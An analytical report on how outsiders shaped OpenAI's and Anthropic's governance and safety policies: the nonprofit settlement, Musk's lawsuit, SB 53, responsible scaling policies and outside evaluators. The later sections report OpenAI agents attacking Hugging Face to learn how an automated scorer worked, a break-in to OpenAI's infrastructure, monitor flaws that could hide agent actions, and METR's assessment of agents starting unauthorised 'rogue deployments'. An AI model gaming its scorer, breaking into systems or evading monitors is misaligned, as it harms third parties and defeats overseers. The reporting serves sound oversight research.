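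OpenAI's safety committee has had the power to halt releases since September 2024. The attorneys general preserved this safeguard, and their role is easy to undervalue because nothing visibly changed. They kept OpenAI from moving the committee into the corporation, and OpenAI must now notify California before making any material change to the committee's authority.

The people who hold these powers may not use them. When OpenAI signed, the committee had four part-time members and no permanent staff, so it depended on managers for information as much as the directors who dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 had. Most of the nonprofit's directors could also sit on the corporation's board. The attorneys general required only two, including the committee's chair, to stay off it, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025)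 that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the business. OpenAI said no other company in the industry gave its mission a stronger place in its governance.

The settlement left the nonprofit better off than the plan of December 2024 would have, because the nonprofit kept control that it would have lost under that plan. But it gave up a great deal compared with OpenAI's 2019 structure, which entitled it to everything above the investors' cap. The nonprofit now owns about a quarter of the shares, so if OpenAI builds AGI and becomes as profitable as its founders once imagined, most of the money will go to investors and staff.

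### How much the campaigners added

The attorneys general probably would have insisted on a fair price anyway. *Rose Chan Loui on OpenAI's gambit to ditch its nonprofit*, recorded before OpenAI published its plan, reports that they had already said they wanted to be convinced the nonprofit would get a fair deal. The stake then being discussed was worth $37.5 billion in a company valued at about $157 billion, or 24 per cent, and the final stake was 26 per cent. Other estimates of the original offer were lower, but on these figures the nonprofit's share hardly rose, and its stake became more valuable mainly because OpenAI's value increased.

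The nonprofit also kept control, which was the bigger change. In 2024, Chan Loui thought that no sum could really make up for losing control. Yet she doubted that the board could hold on against so many investors, and the discussion was mostly about how much the nonprofit should be paid. So an informed observer didn't assume that the attorneys general would preserve the nonprofit's control, and they may have become firmer, or OpenAI more cautious, over the next six months.

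The open letter probably didn't give the attorneys general the idea of keeping OpenAI's nonprofit in control. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review on 9 October 2024, six months before the letter, and this was one of her three aims from the start. She said so after she had succeeded, when she had reason to present it as a long-held aim, but the date of her review is not in doubt. She credits OpenAI's reversal in May 2025 to "engagement and prompting" by herself and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general. OpenAI said it had decided after hearing from civic leaders and talking to both offices, which suggests that the campaigners had some influence, though OpenAI may have mentioned civic leaders out of politeness.

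Campaigners may also have helped less directly. In the Chinese experiment, officials were more likely to inspect a plant when a complaint about it had a few more likes and shares. An elected attorney general might similarly be bolder in taking on one of her country's most valuable companies if Nobel laureates and dozens of local charities are publicly asking her to. The campaigners also did legal research that her staff could check and use. It is hard to tell how much this helped, because Musk's lawsuit was adding pressure in the same direction at the same time.

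The attorneys general did not meet all of the campaigners' demands. They left the assets with OpenAI's own nonprofit and allowed most of its directors to serve on both boards. OpenAI would very likely have taken control away from the nonprofit if no official had been able to object, and the campaigners probably made the officials somewhat more likely to resist. This is a better result than most outsiders have had with OpenAI. It fits resource dependence theory, because OpenAI could replace a donor or a safety researcher, but no one else could give the consent it needed from the attorneys general.

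It is less clear whether the settlement has steered OpenAI's research. The settlement protects a procedure that could stop a release. OpenAI has delayed or shelved models since the settlement, but no public account seems to show that the committee required it to.

### Musk's lawsuit

Outsiders needed the attorneys general partly because few other people can sue a charity for abandoning its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are all of humanity. An ordinary person usually can't sue as one of those beneficiaries.

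Musk had a better claim than most because he had been OpenAI's biggest early donor. He sued in federal court on 5 August 2024, and in November he, his associate Shivon Zilis and xAI expanded the case to 26 claims. They argued that Altman and Greg Brockman had taken Musk's money by promising to run a charity, then built a business for their own benefit. They also accused OpenAI and Microsoft of breaking competition law.

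On 4 March 2025, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to halt OpenAI's restructuring while the case went on (*Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction*, 2025). The crucial question was whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would have obliged OpenAI to use them only for the agreed purpose. The judge called this question "a toss-up". Musk had no contract and relied on emails. In September 2017 he had threatened to stop paying unless OpenAI committed to remaining a nonprofit, and Altman had replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. But OpenAI had evidence that Musk himself had considered turning it into a for-profit company.

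Under the California cases that the judge cited, a court will enforce a condition on a gift if the terms of the gift say the charity must forfeit the money for breaking it. Musk could probably have got such a clause in 2015, when OpenAI badly needed him, and he would then have had much less to prove.

The judge also rejected a claim that OpenAI's directors had made deals to enrich themselves. Under California law, only the attorney general, the charity's members, directors and officers, and people the attorney general has authorised can bring such claims. Musk and Zilis were none of these. They had asked Bonta for authorisation, and when he didn't answer, they named him as a defendant.

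Musk lost this round, but it may have influenced OpenAI more than anything that came later. The judge offered an early trial on the trust claim and wrote that the public suffers "significant and irreparable harm" when its money pays for a nonprofit's conversion into a business. OpenAI therefore had to consider that a court might undo its restructuring after investors had paid for it. Two months later, it dropped the plan to remove the nonprofit's control. Musk had also offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets in February, which made it harder to buy out the nonprofit cheaply, though the judge thought the offer weakened Musk's case.

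The trial opened in April 2026. Musk had dropped his fraud claims days before, which left two of the 26 claims for the jury, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Fortune, 2026). He wanted 150 billion dollars to go to a charitable trust and the court to unwind OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). On 18 May the nine jurors took two hours to decide unanimously that he had sued too late. They found that he knew about OpenAI's conduct before 5 August 2021, more than three years before he filed (Swift and Miller, 2026, *Musk loses US court battle against OpenAI, Altman after three-week trial*). The verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it.

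Neither the jury nor the judge decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding purpose. Musk said he would appeal, but he normally can't until the whole case is over, so he asked the judge for a separate final judgment on the two claims. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*, which follows the case to August 2026, reports that she had not yet granted one. The competition claims were still open, although she had expressed doubts about them because AI companies compete so fiercely. OpenAI had countersued Musk for unfair competition. In July she appointed another federal judge, R. David Proctor, to mediate.

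Although Musk lost, the trial helped other outsiders by making OpenAI's founders testify in public. Much of what is known about the company's early funding comes from that testimony. But a lawsuit is a poor way to steer a company that changes quickly. OpenAI had completed its restructuring six months before Musk's challenge to it came to trial.

### From SB 1047 to SB 53

Attorneys general had power over OpenAI because it was once a charity. They have no such power over Google or Meta, so outsiders need a law to bind every frontier company.

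California's legislature passed an AI safety bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. Developers of models that cost more than 100 million dollars to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the law and caused serious harm. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for amendments, got several, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Elon Musk supported it, as did more than 100 current and former employees of AI companies. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September, objecting that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the danger of their uses.

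Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and a year after the veto he signed a milder law, SB 53. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety policy and follow it, to publish a report with each new frontier model, and to tell the state about serious safety incidents, normally within 15 days. It doesn't require outside audits or a means of shutting models down. Anthropic endorsed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply by following European or federal arrangements instead.

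New York's RAISE Act was also weakened. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned companies from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat offenders. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that removed the ban, cut the maximum fine to $3 million, and brought the text close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027 and will give companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois's SB 315 is a similar state measure.

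These laws require companies to publish safety policies, something outsiders had been asking them to do for years and the leading companies had agreed to do voluntarily. Under SB 53, a company can be fined for ignoring its published policy. But the company still writes the policy, and can weaken it later if it publishes the change and the reasons for it.

### Protection for staff

SB 53 also enacts part of what the "Right to Warn" signatories asked for in 2024. A company may not punish safety staff for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a catastrophic danger if they have reasonable cause to believe it exists. Large developers must let these staff report such dangers internally and anonymously, and must keep whoever reports one informed of their response.

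The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, so an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming may not qualify. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. The signatories had also wanted staff to be able to tell independent experts about dangers, but the law doesn't cover this. A researcher who reports a danger to Bonta's office has some protection, but she has none under this law if she reports it to METR or a journalist.

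This kind of contact is at issue in OpenAI's dismissals of October 2026. Even if the researchers' account is right, SB 53 would probably not have helped them much. A legislature could extend the protection to confidential reports made to an evaluator hired by the company. This would carry little risk of leaks, because the evaluator already has a duty of confidence.

### Laws that companies help to write

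Critics of these laws object that companies shape them. Most of the big developers opposed the demanding bill, which failed, and the mild one that became law asks for roughly what the leading companies already did. New York's bill lost its strongest clause after it passed. Companies and their executives also spend heavily on politics. Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, for example, funded a political group that set out to defeat Alex Bores, the legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. The circle of experts is also small. One of the three leaders of Newsom's expert group, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, later joined Anthropic, though nothing suggests that he had this in mind when he advised Newsom.

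Lobbying may not fully explain the veto. Newsom gave his own reasons, and he might have been cautious without hearing from any technology companies, because California's economy depends heavily on them. But the maximum fine under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, less than OpenAI's revenue for half an hour, which suggests that companies got terms they could accept.

Defenders of the laws reply that even a weak duty binds companies that would never have volunteered for it. A dispute over another Californian law, which requires developers to disclose what they trained their models on, offers some evidence for this. xAI asked a court to suspend that law and lost, and Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers* reports that California has urged an appeals court to uphold the decision. A company rarely sues over a rule that places no burden on it. If disclosure alone is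 enough to make xAI sue, SB 53 may also be changing how less willing companies behave, even if it changes little at Anthropic.

The reply is right about disclosure but doesn't extend to safety itself. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race, a law helps because it sets a minimum level of safety for every team. SB 53 sets no such minimum. It binds each company only to the policy that company has chosen, so a careless company can comply by publishing a careless policy. Outsiders have gained a public document they can criticise and an official who can act if the company departs from it.

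## Document evidence: outside proposals in company safety policies

Outsiders first proposed the frontier safety policies that California now requires. These are companies' published rules on which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. Some companies keep old versions online, so anyone can check which of the outsiders' ideas they adopted and how long they kept them.

Researchers can trace an outside idea into a company's safety policy by dating the proposal, finding where the idea first appears in a company document, comparing the wording, and following it through later versions. The result is harder to dispute than someone's memory of a meeting, but the dates can mislead because outsiders often show companies a draft before publishing it. Similar wording is also weak evidence of outside influence if the same people worked on both texts or changed employers in between. Both have happened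 in AI safety, which is a small field.

### From proposal to policy

The original proposal is METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). METR, then called ARC Evals, published it on 26 September 2023. It asked each developer to settle five matters:

- Limits: which test results would show that it was unsafe to go on building more capable models.
- Protections: which safeguards the developer needed at each stage.
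- Evaluation: how it would notice in time that a model was approaching a limit.
- Response: whether it was prepared to pause if its safeguards fell behind.
- Accountability: how others could check that it was keeping its word.

Anthropic had published its first Responsible Scaling Policy a week earlier, on 19 September, but its own statements suggest that the idea came from METR, then called ARC Evals. In the policy, Anthropic (2023) described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals were developing, and thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". In its announcement, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the framework. A company may thank people out of politeness, but it has little reason to give others credit for the idea behind its main safety policy.

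The two texts match closely on pausing. METR asked whether a developer was "prepared to pause further capability improvements" until its protections were good enough. Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it couldn't comply with its own safety procedures.

Anthropic also specified what would trigger a pause. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each with its own safeguards, and placed its models of the time at ASL-2. It would test a model every three months, and whenever the effective computing power used to train it had grown fourfold. It set the tests to give a warning while the model would still need about six times its current effective computing power to reach the dangerous level, so a model that narrowly avoided a warning would still be below that level after growing fourfold. If a test gave a warning before the next level's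 safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop.

The people behind the proposal were outsiders in that none of them had the right to decide Anthropic's strategy, but they had ties to the company. METR credits Christiano with much of the intellectual content, and he became one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust that same month. METR also thanks Holden Karnofsky, who was married to Anthropic's president. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) recalls working with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. The case is therefore good evidence that trusted advisers can get a company to adopt a detailed procedure, but much weaker evidence of what a researcher without such connections could achieve.

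### The Seoul commitments and the other companies

OpenAI published the first version of its policy, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Anthropic (2026) claims some credit for both and says they followed "within a few months" of its own policy, though Google DeepMind's took about eight months. The British government was also urging companies to adopt such policies in autumn 2023, which gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind another reason to write them.

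At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025. The framework had to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company would keep its models below them. Each company also promised not to develop or release a model it couldn't keep below the thresholds. The commitments therefore contained most of METR's proposal, including the pause, but they were voluntary, and each company could choose its own thresholds.

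METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published detailed policies before the summit. The other signatories had more to do to meet the commitments. Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to 20, and 12 of the 20 had published a policy by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices.

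METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the 12 policies. All included safeguards for released models, some form of accountability, and a process for updating the policy. Eleven covered the security of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Nine set conditions for halting a release, and eight for halting development. Amazon and xAI, for instance, set conditions for halting a release but not for halting development.

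Companies were thus somewhat less willing to promise to stop building a model than to promise to protect it. Cost can't fully explain which commitments they made, because testing models in a way that brings out their full abilities is fairly cheap, yet it was the rarest commitment, appearing in only seven policies. METR's count also treats firm and vague promises alike, and METR is measuring the spread of its own idea. The count doesn't cover whether companies keep these promises, which other groups have tried to score.

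### The pause commitment from 2023 to 2026

In autumn 2023, Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling* called the promise to pause perhaps the most notable aspect of the policy. Evan Hubinger, who already worked at Anthropic, defended policies of this kind in an October post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that such policies were concrete, whereas campaigners for a pause had no coherent policy.

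The promise to pause development always had an exception. METR had suggested that a developer could continue if its rivals were creating unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including intensive lobbying for regulation. The developer would then have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's 2023 exception was narrower. It covered an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state close to causing a global catastrophe, and Anthropic would use it only in consultation with governments.

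Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) kept the commitment not to train or release dangerous models without adequate safeguards, and the 2025 version repeated it in the same words. But the exception to this commitment had grown. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, point to a footnote in the 2024 version under which Anthropic might lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

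Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy in these years. After finishing one round of tests three days late, it extended the interval between tests from three months to six in October 2024, explaining that the shorter interval led to rushed work. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below. In May 2025 it put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect for the first time and narrowed their scope, so that they no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. Anthropic argued that the dangers these safeguards addressed didn't depend much on theft by a few employees. Anthropic recorded every change, and each had a plausible reason, but someone who read only the latest version would not notice their combined effect.

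Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February 2026 and replaced the promise. Anthropic now separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought the whole industry should do. It would keep its existing safeguards. The stronger ones, for more capable models, became recommendations that it "cannot commit to following" alone. It still promised to delay a highly capable model in two situations:

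- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then wait until it can make a strong argument that the danger is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the danger. It will then wait until its own safeguards are as good.

Williams and Freund describe this as a change of starting point. Anthropic used to promise strong safeguards, which it could lower if its rivals had weaker ones. It now promises weaker safeguards, which it will raise if its rivals raise theirs or if it is clearly ahead.

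Readers complained that parts of the new text were unclear, and in April Anthropic (2026) added that it remained free to pause whenever it thought fit. In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, the company wrote that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. A company is always free to pause, so outsiders can learn something about Anthropic's attitude from these statements, but they get no commitment to hold it to.

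### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic gave three main reasons for the change: it had found it much harder than expected to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and some safeguards for the higher levels might be impossible for one company to achieve. On the last point, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive who told TIME that there was no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead".

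Karnofsky, who had helped to pitch the idea from outside, moved to Anthropic in January 2025 and led the work on the new version. He writes that a substantial voluntary pause was never a core goal of the original effort, though he accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The pause is more prominent in the 2023 documents than in his account. METR wrote that year that a policy might include an indefinite pause if AI threatened human extinction.

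He also describes a problem that outsiders could not have seen in the policy's text. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or putting security so far ahead of everything else that the effect would be similar. The policy therefore gave staff an incentive to conclude that a model was still below the threshold. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before it rewrote the policy, Anthropic decided that its newest model did not cross the old threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that this was becoming difficult to rule out with confidence. The new version replaced that threshold with a higher one.

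### Whether one company's pause would help

The defence of the change is that a pause by one company may not make anyone safer. If Anthropic stopped and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic could no longer do research on the most capable models. Armstrong and colleagues' model of the race supports this. In it, a leader can slow down only as much as its lead allows without being overtaken, which is close to what Anthropic still promises to do.

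Karnofsky doubts that a pause would alarm governments into acting, because the evidence of danger is likely to be ambiguous for a long time. Anthropic adopted its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk of its models helping to make biological weapons was low. Nine months later, after a large randomised trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high. Karnofsky thinks most people would see a company that paused on such evidence as raising a false alarm.

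Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but see several drawbacks in the change. The old promise made it more embarrassing to release a model without adequate safeguards. A pause would have been a credible warning, whereas few people will react if a company reports that the risk is unacceptable but releases the model anyway. Other companies modelled their policies on Anthropic's and may now weaken them. Williams and Freund also argue that if one company can't solve the problem alone, Anthropic should push harder for regulation than it has. They still think it better to drop a promise openly than to keep one the company wouldn't honour, and they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause.

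The defence is stronger for long pauses than for short ones. In summer 2026 Anthropic stopped its riskier training for several weeks and still released a new model, Claude Opus 5.5, in September. It could have kept a promise to stop for up to a month when a test gave a warning, and outsiders could have checked it. Anthropic's remaining promise is hard to check because it depends on "clear evidence" about what competitors will soon build, and it may never apply while several companies are close together.

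### OpenAI's rule on competitors

OpenAI had made a similar allowance for rivals almost a year earlier. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, it reserved the right to relax its safeguards if another company released a highly capable system without comparable ones. To do so, OpenAI would have to confirm that this had happened, announce the change publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully add to the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

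On paper, this was firmer than Anthropic's 2026 commitment, because OpenAI's normal requirements stayed in force until a rival lowered its safety standards. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether it had met the conditions, and a company in a close race would be tempted to judge leniently.

OpenAI's policy also contained a rule that may have delayed work. According to METR's comparison, a model that reaches the "critical" threshold needs safeguards during its development, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. This rule required OpenAI's partial pause of work on GPT-6 Astra in August 2026, but the company might well have paused work anyway, so soon after the Hugging Face break-in.

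### Readable reasoning

A second proposal concerns models' written reasoning, or chain of thought. On 11 March 2025 METR published a post on why it is good for this reasoning to be legible and faithful, meaning that people can read it and that it reflects how the model reached its answer. OpenAI researchers had published a paper on monitoring models' reasoning the day before, so OpenAI can't have got the idea from METR's post.

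The fullest version came that July in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, which Korbak and Balesni led. The paper asked developers to measure how well overseers can follow a model's reasoning, publish the results, and consider them when deciding how to train a model and whether to release it. It also warned that new architectures could make the reasoning harder to read.

Staff at most of the leading companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon, co-wrote the paper with researchers from METR, Redwood Research and the British government's AI Security Institute. But they signed as individuals and did not commit their employers to anything.

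It is hard to say whether the proposal came from outsiders or from AI companies. When the paper appeared, Korbak worked for the British institute and Balesni for Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them in October 2026. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was also an author.

In December 2025, OpenAI took up the easiest part of the request by publishing a set of tests for how well people can monitor a model's reasoning. But readable reasoning had not become a standard part of safety policies. It is not among the nine common elements listed in METR's comparison from that month.

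GPT-6 Astra was the first serious test of whether OpenAI would accept a less capable design to keep the reasoning readable. Pachocki disputed a September 2026 press report that Astra revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI later issued a statement in favour of monitorable models, but it did not rule out any design. OpenAI could settle the dispute by running its own tests on Astra and its predecessor and publishing both sets of results. If Astra scored much worse than its predecessor, OpenAI would have endorsed the paper's aim while moving away from it.

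### What the companies kept, and the cost

Companies have mostly kept the documentation requirements in METR's proposal. Anthropic still sets thresholds, names an officer responsible for the policy, and has its board approve changes. In 2026 it added regular risk reports and, in some cases, outside review. California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they set their thresholds, so this is no longer voluntary for them. Documentation takes staff time and causes companies some embarrassment.

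Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards took more work. The company had to build classifiers, which are programs that detect and block dangerous requests and answers, and fit them into its products. It also had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers blocked, and get the partners that sell its models to run the same checks. Anthropic describes the costs as "reasonable". Karnofsky believes that Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without something very much like the policy. He worked on the policy and may overrate it, but he is also unsure the result was worth the effort, and says the policy may have drawn security staff away from more useful work. Someone who only wanted to advertise the policy would be unlikely to mention these doubts. If he is right, METR and its allies did steer Anthropic, and the change has lasted since May 2025.

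The promise to pause lasted 29 months. There is no public evidence that it ever stopped a training run, so it may have required nothing of Anthropic beyond some planning. Anthropic gave it up when its leaders expected to reach the next thresholds soon and rivals were close. Theory predicts that gains will weaken as competition makes them harder to keep, and in this case the company gave up the promise before keeping it became difficult.

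## Direct inspection: evaluators given access to company systems

Outsiders need to see a company's models and records and talk to its staff to check whether it follows its published safety policy. Since 2023 the leading companies have given a few evaluators increasing access. The evaluators have no authority over the companies. They can only investigate, tell the company what they found, and publish as much as their agreement allows.

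### From testing models to checking arguments

METR has done much of this work. Its *Featured Research* lists the evaluations by date, starting with GPT-4 and Claude in March 2023. For the next two and a half years, METR mainly tested individual models, usually around their release, to see how much they could do on their own. Such tests need little cooperation from a model's developer, and METR ran them on several Chinese models from DeepSeek and Qwen without their developers' involvement.

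Companies that cooperated more with evaluators also exercised more control over them. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw chain of thought, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published. A test of a finished model also comes late, after the company has chosen the design and paid for the training.

In October 2025, METR began to check companies' arguments as well as their models. Anthropic wanted an outside opinion on its pilot report about the risk that its models might sabotage its work. It gave METR sample data from its alignment tests, an unredacted draft of its internal review, and the evidence behind its conclusion that Claude Opus 4 was below one of its capability thresholds (METR, 2025). METR also asked Anthropic to confirm the assumptions its assessment would depend on, but could not publish the answers. METR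 admitted that its methods would not work against a developer who tried to manipulate the review. In March 2026, METR reviewed a similar report on Claude Opus 4.6, again with access to the unredacted text (METR, 2026).

### The review of May 2026

METR's next review shows in detail what this kind of access can achieve. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. The company treated automation of AI research, the field it knows best, as an early warning of automation in all other fields. Most of its autonomy tests had become too easy for the model, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff.

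The survey's most important question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level Anthropic researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50 per cent. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) points out that this covers everything from 0 to 50 per cent. If all 16 people had put the chance at 40 per cent, their answers would have been the same as if they had all thought it impossible. METR suggested adding an option below 1 per cent, or letting people enter any figure.

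METR also thought the survey nudged staff towards low answers. Anthropic had told them that it would use the results to rule a higher safety level in or out, and a heading above the key question mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see". Five of the 16 still gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but apparently not the 11 who had given the answer it hoped for. Four of the five then settled on "unlikely". Checking only the alarming answers corrects errors in only one direction, even if everyone involved is honest. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

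Anthropic had tried to show that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate AI research. METR replied that AI could speed up progress dramatically without full automation, for example if models ran all the experiments while people chose the overall direction. It also wanted Anthropic to argue explicitly, rather than assume, that automation would appear in AI research before it appeared in other dangerous fields.

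METR still agreed that the risk was very low. It had measured the model's abilities itself, and by then the public had been using Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of science. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion without this outside evidence. Public use provides no such evidence about a model that a company keeps for its own researchers or has yet to release, so an evaluator would have to rely much more on what the company supplied.

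### The original and updated reviews

METR began its official review on 6 March, sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered two versions on 27 April. The original version covers the risk report as it stood then, while the updated version accounts for corrections METR expected Anthropic to make.

METR dropped two of its nine points from the updated version. The more serious one was that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a no. Anthropic had written that none of the participants believed Opus 4.6 met the threshold, but the fifth employee had never directly answered the follow-up question. The other was that Anthropic had left out the word "modest" when describing the software improvements, which slightly overstated the result. METR expected Anthropic to correct both passages.

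The other seven points stayed, including four that METR rated significant. They concerned the survey's design and the reasoning, which Anthropic could not fix by changing a sentence. METR therefore reached the same verdict in both versions, that the conclusion was right but Anthropic's evidence didn't establish it. The main difference is that METR criticised the presentation of the evidence in the original but not in the updated version. Someone who read only the updated review might not learn that Anthropic had misreported its survey unless they reached the appendix. METR sensibly published both and recommended the original.

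Anthropic asked for no redactions, but it had the right to veto the whole review, which METR says it wants to avoid in future. Anthropic had let METR announce that a review was under way, so people would at least have noticed if it had never been published.

### Four companies at once

Less than two weeks later, METR published a broader study, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each provided their most capable internal model, with its raw chain of thought, and private information about how they used and monitored AI. METR examined whether a "rogue deployment" was possible, meaning a group of AI agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that the companies' agents could plausibly have started a small one in February or March, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR expected this to change substantially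 within months.

The companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But until a company approved the use of its private information, it could have left the project without METR telling anyone, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. A company has most reason to leave when the findings look bad, so undisclosed withdrawals would tend to make the industry appear safer than it is.

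METR acknowledged that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it challenged. It also acknowledged that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the main question, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. Such comparisons would be useful to outsiders trying to steer a company, because executives may care less about the absolute level of risk than about looking worse than a rival.

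### Inside OpenAI in summer 2026

On 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research began a separate trial of embedded evaluation at OpenAI. Each sent one researcher to study the company's system for monitoring its agents. According to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could read internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff, but they worked under escort, on devices that never left the building. In three weeks they found several weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from the monitor. OpenAI later told them that it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting safeguards in use, but they have not verified this.

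OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary in October. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it had removed. There are good reasons to keep the details of a security flaw private, at least until someone has fixed it, but a company can do that and still disclose that it made a redaction.

OpenAI also invited METR and Redwood to examine the attack itself. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI at the end of July. In their first drafts they complained of gaps in the data, and OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents at work and more than 70,000 messages and files the agents had exchanged.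 They concluded that the agents had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how OpenAI's automated scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

The visits were a modest success for the evaluators, who got better access by writing down exactly what was missing. But the investigation was still limited. OpenAI chose the period it covered, and the terms excluded earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and OpenAI's plans for preventing another attack. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the reading to AI agents, which they say were often unreliable. They quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning in their private report, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one.

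They could therefore describe the agents' behaviour much better than they could explain why OpenAI's training had produced it. METR has since asked for more access in such cases. According to The Decoder, it wants investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of the data to see what difference it made.

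### The terms of embedded evaluation

All of these were short visits or reviews of documents that a company had chosen to share. An embedded evaluator stays longer and can follow up on what she finds. Amodei proposed embedded evaluators in "We Must Pace the Frontier" in September 2026, and Altman promised to match the proposal. Reuters reported in October that Anthropic and OpenAI had bargained for considerable control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets, but that Anthropic had become more flexible.

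Anthropic announced its terms for outside evaluators on 15 October, and CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. In the first, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need permission to publish. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report on these terms. In the second, evaluators get more information and don't need permission to publish, though Anthropic can redact their work and they can dispute the redactions in public. The third adds access similar to an employee's, which only METR has, for six of its staff. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encourages its own staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues who work on alignment risks.

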